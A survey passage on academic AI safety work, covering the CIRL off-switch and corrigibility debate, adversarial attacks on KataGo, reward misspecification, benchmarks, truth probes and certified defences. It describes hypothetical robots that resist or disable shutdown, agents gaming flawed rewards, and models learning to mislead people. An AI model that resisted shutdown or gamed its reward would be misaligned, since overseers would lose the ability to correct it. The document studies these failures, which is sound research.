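These calculations use the robot's own beliefs. If a programmer forgets the harmful case, the robot gives a value of −20 zero probability. It then values acting and waiting equally, at 10 each, so the slightest disadvantage to asking or chance of human error will make it act. In reality, acting is still worth 1 on average and waiting is still worth 7.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made this criticism using an example in which some robots have a faulty reward function. The robot can take an action worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, or a safe alternative worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. The −50 outcome therefore occurs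 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No strategy open to the human can make up for this loss, since the best possible outcome is worth only 2. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Carey, whose work MIRI supported, also tried several repairs. Engineers could hard-code the robot to shut down on command, which gives the human a strategy with an average value of 0.9, but this fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the button. They could give it a large reward for shutting down, but then it also shuts down when it is working properly. Or they could give it a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down, but whether this works depends on trivial details, such as whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward.

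Milli and her colleagues at the centre had already proposed a partial safeguard against wrong models. Their robot follows human orders for a set number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts those orders. Carey objected that this check catches only some kinds of error and leaves the robot incorrigible when it has errors the check misses. He wanted shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers could verify, so that shutdown would still work if the prior or the reward function were wrong.

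Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raises a related objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and prints an exchange between him and Russell. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only while the human still has something to teach it. The robot could instead resist shutdown, learn everything it can about the human by other means, and then act on what it learned. If it interprets people slightly wrongly, it will end up with the wrong goal and no reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned a version of this problem in the off-switch paper. They listed as a limitation that their robot could learn only from the human's decision, and noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

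Russell replied that the argument works only if the designers give the robot a prior that rules out what people really want. A robot that starts with broad uncertainty will converge gradually, and in the meantime it will act cautiously and ask permission. He also thought that if the prior excludes the true preferences but includes a set that differs from them by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value. He added that continuing to observe while refusing to shut down is an action that could do harm, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line, so the robot should ask about that too.

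Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also believes that any value-learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on values far from human ones. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the central disagreement is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that it can't correct.

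Russell's reply shows that not every error in the prior is dangerous. But his 99.9% figure assumes that a small error in describing human preferences leads to a small loss of value, which is what his critics doubt. The reply also does not answer Carey's practical point that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and that the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

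Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to build the robot's uncertainty about human goals into a modern neural network, which developers train by adjusting it towards better scores. Russell said this was true only of systems based purely on deep learning. He pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which combines neural networks with a traditional search through possible moves.

### Attacks on game-playing programs

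Gleave, a doctoral student at the centre from 2017 to 2023, studied how trained systems behave against an opponent looking for their weaknesses. Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning altered what the system observed. In experiments published in 2020, Gleave and colleagues instead trained attackers, called "adversarial policies", that played against the victim in simulated robotics games and could affect it only through their own actions. The attackers seemed to behave almost at random, yet they made their opponents fail, often by provoking small changes in what the opponents did.

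However, the victims in those games played worse than people, so more capable systems might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. Five of the 11 authors were at Berkeley, including Russell, and most of the others were at FAR.AI, the research organisation Gleave founded.

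KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It improves these judgements by searching through possible continuations, as AlphaZero does. It learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any easily exploited weakness.

The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but the researchers let it query a copy of KataGo's network without limit. It could not read the network's parameters. They started it from random settings and trained it only on its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against such a strong opponent and learn little, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

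The first attacker, the pass-adversary, tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The rule stopped the attack completely and barely affected KataGo's strength.

They trained a new attacker against the defended version, and it found a different weakness. This attacker, called the cyclic-adversary, gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole group. Even this attacker took less than 14% as much computation to train as KataGo.

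| Attacker | Version of KataGo | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | Original | None | 99.9% |
| Pass-adversary, with better prediction of KataGo | Original | 8 positions | 88% |
| Cyclic-adversary | Defended against the pass trick | None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Cyclic-adversary | Defended against the pass trick | 4,096 positions | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
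| Cyclic-adversary | Original | 10 million positions | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. More search made the attack less reliable, but the attacker still won most games against a version that searched 10 million positions. The attackers play Go so badly that amateurs beat them, which rules out the possibility that the researchers had just trained a better player.

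The cyclic attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win unaided. In separate work published in 2022, Timbers and colleagues found a similar weakness in a copy of AlphaZero, winning 65% of games against it when it searched 800 positions per move.

Attempts to defend KataGo have had limited success. The rule about passing worked only against the trick it was designed for. Another defence, adversarial training, adds games against the attacker to the program's training. Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo trained this way and found that they still had the underlying weakness.

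The Go attack is good evidence that very high average performance does not guarantee good performance against an adversary. Wang and colleagues chose Go because they expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, and they argue that many other systems are therefore probably vulnerable too. That is a reasonable guess, but a Go program and a chatbot have little in common, so researchers would have to test other systems separately. The attack also depended on KataGo staying the same while the attacker practised, although an attacker has the same advantage against any program that people can download and run.

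Russell took the result as support for building systems whose behaviour designers can prove, since nobody could explain how KataGo worked or predict its blunder. The result counts against relying on tests of average performance, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a provably safe program of similar strength. It also weakens his use of AlphaZero in the argument with Yudkowsky. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with search and has a goal its designers defined exactly, yet it failed in a way they had not foreseen.

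### Work in 2025 and 2026

Of the doctoral students on the centre's September 2026 list, five started in 2020 and four in 2022, but only one, Karim Abdel Sadek, started in 2025. This is weak evidence that the centre is taking fewer students, because the list may be out of date and missing newer ones. Abdel Sadek works on better ways to learn human preferences and on how AI systems generalise beyond their training.

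The centre still studies assistance games. Cassidy Laidlaw has worked on methods for solving them at a larger scale, which is necessary before the games can be of much practical use. Arnaud Fickinger has been adding ideas from social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences, because the original game has only one human. Mark Bedaywi combines assistance games with the study of how AI assistants fail.

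Several researchers at the centre have studied when a machine should ask for help or hand over control, a choice similar to the robot's in the off-switch game. Ben Plaut, a postdoc with Russell, thinks many safety failures come from models handling unfamiliar inputs badly. He planned a project with an intern, Juan Liévano, on learning when mistakes can't be undone. Trial and error works poorly in such cases, so a learner needs another way to find out what is safe. Another postdoc, Khanh Nguyen, has developed ways for AI systems to ask questions that reflect what they are unsure about. Dillon Sandhu, an intern, has been building a benchmark of how well agents based on large language models yield control to avoid failure. The off-switch robot decides whether to wait by comparing expected values, but a language model has no explicit prior to inspect, so researchers have to measure whether it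 gives up control when it should.

Theoretical work on the off switch has also continued. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on the version of the game in which the human sees only part of the situation. It includes a formal test of whether the switch works, which requires the machine to end up off if it waits and the human tells it to turn off. It also adds a penalty that the machine calculates by comparing its action with doing nothing, much like the side-effect penalty in *Concrete Problems*.

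## Jacob Steinhardt's students at Berkeley

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, started a research group at Berkeley in 2019. It is separate from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, though Russell and Dragan have both written papers with him. The group's best-known work measures what language models can do and examines what happens inside them.

### From proofs to measurement

Steinhardt finished his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang in 2018. According to his old Stanford page, he wanted machine-learning systems that were provably secure against every attack of a given kind, not just those researchers had already tried. In 2015 he wrote an essay on the long-term and short-term challenges of AI safety. He worked at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI before joining Berkeley's statistics department in fall 2019.

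Steinhardt's time at OpenAI seems to have changed his interests. The notes to Imbue's interview *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, from around 2021, mention that he learned about scaling there. They list GPT-3 and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with size, data and computing power, as the work that had influenced him most. By then he was "really obsessed" with measurement. He compared AI to climate change, where he thought it would have been better to act before regular heat waves persuaded people that something was wrong. Subtle measurements made earlier action possible, he said, and helped people interpret the extreme weather when it came.

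By April 2025, Steinhardt was an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI. He was also chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab he co-founded. Some of his support came from funders other than those who paid for the first safety students. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* lists an early-career fellowship he received in 2023.

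### Students and co-advisers

Steinhardt co-advised many of his students with other professors, and the students' topics often reflected the other professor's field. Dan Hendrycks, whom he advised with the security researcher Dawn Song, is the clearest case. The dblp bibliography *Jacob Steinhardt* lists 14 papers by Hendrycks and Steinhardt between 2019 and 2022, 11 of them with Song. Many of the early ones are about images that make vision systems fail.

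Ruiqi Zhong wrote five papers with Steinhardt and Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor of natural-language processing, including several on using language models to describe how two collections of text differ. Meena Jagadeesan wrote four with Steinhardt and the statistician Michael Jordan, on matching markets, recommender systems and competition between companies. Joint papers alone do not prove joint supervision, but Open Philanthropy named Steinhardt as one of Jagadeesan's advisers in its fellowship announcements.

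This range of topics suggests that Steinhardt does not expect students to follow one agenda. He probably wants them to be able to defend unusual ideas. In the interview, he said that he had to learn to write good papers without a template, which later made him comfortable with unusual ideas because he knew he could present them.

Some people also worked with Steinhardt before they came to Berkeley. Collin Burns was at Columbia when he co-wrote his first benchmark paper with the group in 2020, and at Berkeley a year later. Alexander Pan was at Caltech when he led the group's study of flawed rewards, and he was still publishing with Steinhardt in 2026. A joint project lets a professor see how someone works before accepting them as a student, so it may have counted for more than a written application.

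### MMLU and MATH

In 2020, most tests of language models covered grammar, reading and common sense, and new models matched human scores on them within about a year. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder benchmark, known as MMLU. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.

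A researcher tests a model by giving it up to five solved questions from a subject, then a new one, and checking which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. The model needs no training on the subject first, so the score mainly reflects what it learned from its original training text.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
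| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | 26.0% |
| Crowd workers without special training | 34.5% |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained to answer questions | 48.9% |
| Experts (estimated) | 89.8% |

For the expert score, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on a real exam when they could find it, and otherwise made an educated guess.

GPT-3's three smaller versions did no better than chance, so nobody could have predicted the largest version's score from theirs. The largest version's accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It could recite the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues were particularly worried by the poor results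 on law and morality, because future models would need knowledge of both.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) compiled 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions for a test with less to memorise, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. He can choose two yellow marbles or any of six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. The model has to produce the answer itself, and a program checks it against the correct one. Each problem comes with a worked solution, which models can train on.

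The models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. Six university students had an hour to try 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, making only arithmetic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. GPT-3 had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹. They concluded that large improvements would require new algorithms.

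AI companies adopted both benchmarks, probably in part because a program can compute a single score for each. Google's *UL2* (2022) used MMLU to compare a new 20-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.2%, with older models. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), from the French company Mistral AI, cites both benchmarks.

Hendrycks and colleagues had expected MMLU to remain a useful target for a long time, but it lasted only a few years. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the estimated expert score, and in September 2024 that its o1 model scored about 95% on MATH problems. When all the best models score this high on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to compare them, and they call it saturated. Newer tests use harder problems. *MathNet* (2026) has 30,676 olympiad-level math problems, and the best model in its published results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored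 78.4%.

The calculation for MATH correctly showed the need for new methods, but not how soon they would arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering, but models like o1 do well largely because their developers trained them to do this.

Neither benchmark tests whether a model is safe, and critics say that such tests mostly measure capability. Steinhardt would presumably answer with his climate analogy, since people can prepare for a dangerous ability only if they see it coming. But this defence works best if the measurements give early warning, and the MMLU scores of GPT-3's smaller versions gave none.

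### More capable agents and flawed rewards

GPT-3's jump on MMLU was an improvement, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that greater capability can also suddenly make a system worse at what its designers want. People had already seen many cases of reward hacking, but few had systematically studied when it happens.

Pan and colleagues used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the video game River Raid. For each, they defined a true reward, representing what the designer wanted, and one or more flawed versions of it. They trained agents on a flawed reward and scored them on the true one. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

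| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
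| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In this simulation, the agent controls some of the cars, including ones waiting to join a highway. It is rewarded for fast traffic, which usually means short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

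This can raise the average speed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, nine travel at 30 and one at 0, for an average of 27, but the people in the waiting car never arrive.

Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a phase transition. They found four, which a designer who looked only at smaller agents would not have predicted. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were also strongly correlated, so a designer could easily have thought the flawed reward was good enough.

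Capabilities other than model size also affected the true reward. Letting the traffic agent control acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while leaving the flawed reward about the same. In River Raid, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did when the flawed reward gave too little weight to smooth movement.

Since trends gave so little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task. The goal is to detect whether an agent is behaving abnormally, given a trusted agent that performs only moderately well. They also built some simple baseline detectors.

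The experiments are good evidence that more capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, which *Concrete Problems* had only suggested. But Pan and colleagues chose the nine flaws themselves, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The COVID-19 result also depends on what counts as failure. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored badly because the true reward counted the political harm of acting before people could see the danger, and some people would prefer its policy anyway.

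These agents were also tiny compared with language models. Pan, Jagadeesan and others in the group studied reward hacking by language models in a 2024 paper. Zhong, Steinhardt and others wrote *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which appeared at a 2025 conference. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Steinhardt had investigated why safety training sometimes fails to stop language models from giving harmful answers.

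### Finding what a model represents as true

A language model can give a false answer even when its internal computations contain the right one. It may be imitating a common misconception, for example, or its training may have rewarded false answers that human raters believed. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the right answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes before producing its output. They wanted a method that didn't need labels, meaning correct answers supplied by people, because people may not know the answers to questions they ask a much more capable system.

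Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, x⁺ answered "Yes" and x⁻ answered "No". The researchers run the model on both and record its activations. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two sets of activations would come from the last word.

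Next they train a probe, a small formula that turns the activations into a probability p that the text is true. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No", the loss is

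(0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.3² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

Giving 0.5 to both would produce a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and giving 1 to one and 0 to the other would produce a loss of 0. The researchers answer the question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which here gives 0.75.

The loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so it does not determine which of them a high number means. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way that could, in principle, settle this without labels.

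They tried the method on six models and ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the data. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels got 83.7%, which they treated as a ceiling. The probe trained without labels also depended less on the wording of the question.

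A harder test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when the researchers asked it directly, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model represented correct answers it didn't give, or the prompt may just have been unfamiliar, since Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect. They did not test the method on models that were actively lying because they knew of no suitable test.

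### DeepMind's criticism

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argued that the method does not discover knowledge. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, an alumnus of the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

They began with a short proof that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 to x⁺ and 0 to x⁻ when the question has the property, and 0 to x⁺ and 1 to x⁻ when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0.

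The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it would. They took film reviews that a model was supposed to judge as positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some perfectly.

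Real data rarely contains anything so odd, so they next added the opinion of a character called Alice to each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the reviewer's. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes in this experiment differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company, although they did well on other topics.

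Farquhar and colleagues also compared the method with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data varies most and ignores logical consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain. Burns and colleagues had already reported that a version based on principal components averaged 70.1% accuracy in their tests, about one point lower than the original method. Most of the method's success therefore seems to come from comparing the "Yes" and "No" versions rather than from the loss.

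Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be too many, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents what all sorts of people believe. They admitted they did not know exactly what their own probes had found. The "Alice" probe, for instance, might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

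The original accuracy figures still stand, and Farquhar and colleagues also got good results on unmodified reviews. But the criticism defeats the argument that consistency is enough to identify truth, which was the reason for trusting the method where nobody can check the answers. Training a probe with labels avoids the problem only when people know the correct answers, so neither approach is yet reliable for a system that knows more than its supervisors.

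### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

A probe can find information in a model without explaining how the model uses it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps of the computation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for one small ability of GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. All five authors listed Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, as an affiliation. Only Steinhardt also listed Berkeley, so the study is part of his research but isn't evidence of whom his group trained.

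They studied unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary" as the next word. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of them, in seven classes, that do most of the work. The main steps are:

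1. Some heads notice that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Others use this to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, copy the name they still attend to, which is "Mary".

To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on one sentence but replaced a single head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped sharply, that head mattered. They started with heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards. They then checked what each head did and found, for example, that the three main name movers copied the name they were given more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

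When the researchers disabled the name movers, backup heads that had been doing little unexpectedly took over. This makes circuits hard to find, because removing one part changes what the others do. Another surprise was that a few heads consistently pushed against the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit could do the task alone, included every head involved and contained no unnecessary ones. The circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest of these tests. They did not study the model's other main layers in detail, although the model could not do the task when nearly all of those layers were disabled. The study therefore gives a detailed but partial explanation of how one old, small model completes one kind of sentence.

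Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of such sentences right, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The figures probably differ because of the scoring. Wang and colleagues required only that the model give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", while the later figure apparently requires "Mary" to be the most likely next word.

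Some researchers now build AI agents to do interpretability research. This circuit is so well known that an agent tested on it may recall the circuit rather than discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5, when asked, describes the circuit's main classes of heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

### Papers of 2025 and 2026

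Steinhardt was an author of 13 papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences in 2025, according to ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob*. Several continue to study what models represent internally. Jiahai Feng, Russell and Steinhardt worked on probes that monitor what a language model represents about the state of the world. In *LatentQA*, presented at a 2026 conference, Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt taught a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. These descriptions are far more informative than the yes-or-no answers from contrast-consistent search, but a fluent description can still be wrong, and checking what the model really represents is as hard as before.

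Erik Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an attacker can combine models that are each safe alone to do something harmful, so testing models one at a time can miss dangers. Yaowen Ye, Cassidy Laidlaw and Steinhardt found that when human supervision is unreliable, repeatedly improving the training examples matters more than learning from people's preferences. Steinhardt and a large group of other researchers also published advice on building rigorous benchmarks for AI agents.

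The Berkeley group's papers are becoming harder to identify. Steinhardt wrote some of the newest with Sarah Schwettmann, his co-founder at Transluce, including a January 2026 paper on language-model circuits made of individual neurons. MATS, a research training programme outside the university, also lists him as a mentor.

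## Stanford's groups

Steinhardt began his safety research at Stanford as a doctoral student of Percy Liang, who works on machine learning and natural language. Stanford had no equivalent of the Center for Human-Compatible AI when he started. Safety research there grew inside laboratories that already studied machine learning or software verification, and some of its main contributors probably thought of their field as ordinary machine learning.

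### Percy Liang's group

In May 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years to support Liang and about three graduate students. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, he planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda. He listed four possible starting topics: resistance to attacks, checking that a learning system's software does what it should, models that know when they are uncertain, and telling systems their goals in ordinary language. Liang believed experiments could show progress on all four. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, though that would be much harder to check.

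Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but it did not set his research agenda. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, had doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him it was useful. Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew the grant based partly on how well the work brought students into the field. It later gave Liang's research another $1.5 million over three years.

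### Certified defences

In the 2010s, researchers kept proposing defences against images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, but the defences failed as soon as someone designed a better attack. One team broke seven defences from a 2018 conference.

Aditi Raghunathan, another of Liang's doctoral students, worked with Steinhardt and Liang to find a proof that would cover future attacks too (*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Their certificate applies to one network and one image. It guarantees that no attacker can make the network misclassify that image by changing each pixel by at most ε. They set ε to 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white.

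Let f(x) be the network's score for a wrong answer minus its score for the right one, so an attack succeeds if it makes f positive. If f were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the attacker's best move would be to change every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises f. With ε = 0.1 and three pixels weighted 2, −1 and 3, this raises f by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. If f starts at −1, it can therefore rise no higher than −0.4, so no attack of this size can succeed on that image.

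In a neural network, the effect of each pixel depends on the rest of the image. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore use the largest total effect that the pixels could have anywhere in the region the attacker can reach:

f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁

Here x̃ is the altered image and ‖∇f‖₁ adds up the sizes of the pixels' effects. Finding this maximum exactly takes too long, so they solve an easier problem, a semidefinite program, whose answer may be too high but is never too low. If f stays below zero for every wrong answer even with this overestimate, they certify the image.

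The overestimate was too high to be useful for networks trained in the usual way. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore included it in the training objective, which made the network easier to certify. They tested the result on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network misread 4.2% of unaltered digits, and the certificate guaranteed that no permitted attack could raise the error above 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised it to about 16%, so the true worst-case error was between about 16% and 35%.

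The guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits, of which simple networks usually misread only around 2%. The method also worked only for networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output). Other researchers had trained a larger network against attacks, without any guarantee, and its worst observed error was 11% even when attackers could change each pixel three times as much.

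In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) extended the idea to networks with more layers. A typical unit in these networks computes z = max(x, 0). They rewrote this as the three conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0. The last condition makes z equal either 0 or x, and the first two make it the larger one. Their program also accounts for which values different units can have at the same time, whereas linear programming, an older method, treats each unit separately and so allows combinations that could never occur.

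They compared the methods on three networks, using 1,000 test digits and the same limit of 0.1 per pixel. The percentages after the first column of results are upper limits on the error, so lower is better.

| Network | Error under a known attack | First certificate | Linear programming | New certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the first certificate | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| Trained with linear programming | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
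| Four layers, trained only against attacks | 9% | Does not apply | 100% | 18% |

The new certificate lowered the limit for the original network from 35% to 20% without changing the network. It also gave a useful guarantee for a network trained without regard to certification, for which linear programming could guarantee nothing. But each digit took about 25 minutes to certify on a four-core processor. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proved that under mild assumptions the certificate is exact for networks with one hidden layer, and explained why it is usually too pessimistic for networks with several.

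A larger problem is that the proof covers only small changes to each pixel, a restriction that *Unsolved Problems* later criticised. Raghunathan and colleagues knew of this limit, but nobody had a good mathematical description of other changes, such as rewording a text while keeping its meaning. An attacker can type anything into a chatbot, so it isn't clear what a similar certificate would cover there.

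### WILDS

Liang's group also studied what *Concrete Problems* called distributional shift, in which conditions change without an attacker causing it. Researchers had often tested for it with artificial changes, such as recolouring handwritten digits. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) instead brought together ten datasets with realistic changes. Liang's doctoral students Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa led the project and worked with specialists in fields such as wildlife monitoring and medicine to choose the datasets.

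Some of the datasets test a model on data from a source it wasn't trained on. For example, a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from several hospitals and tested on slides from another. In others, the training data includes every group of people or places but has few examples of some, and the model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

One dataset combines the two. A model has to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. The researchers train it on images from before 2013 and test it on images from 2016 or later. A standard model was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa, which had far fewer training images. The average accuracy alone would not show how badly it did in Africa.

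A model may score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, rather than because the place is new. In one dataset, models learn to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and are tested on North American ones. Densely planted wheat is harder to pick apart, and planting density varies by region. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model, where they had enough data, that also learned from images of the new region, and tested both models on the same images. The difference between the two scores is a better measure of how much the shift lowers performance.

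Models trained with standard methods did substantially worse under the changed conditions in all ten WILDS datasets, and existing methods for dealing with shifts did not close the gap. But Koh and colleagues had deliberately chosen datasets with large drops in accuracy. They left out several realistic ones, including restaurant reviews by new users and street scenes in new places, because accuracy barely fell. WILDS is therefore useful for testing remedies but can't show how often changed conditions cause serious failures.

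### HELM

Liang also directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, the centre's best-known evaluation. MMLU had given each model a single accuracy score. Liang and colleagues designed HELM to measure several qualities in the same situations, so that people could see when a model was better in one way and worse in another.

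At launch, HELM covered 30 models from 12 organisations, with 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric. A scenario is a particular use, such as summarising news articles in English. Besides accuracy, the metrics covered:

- calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy
- robustness to changes such as typing errors
- fairness, for example when a question is in a different dialect
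- bias, toxicity and efficiency

Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of core scenario and metric. Another 26 scenarios tested specific abilities and risks, such as writing disinformation or reproducing copyrighted text.

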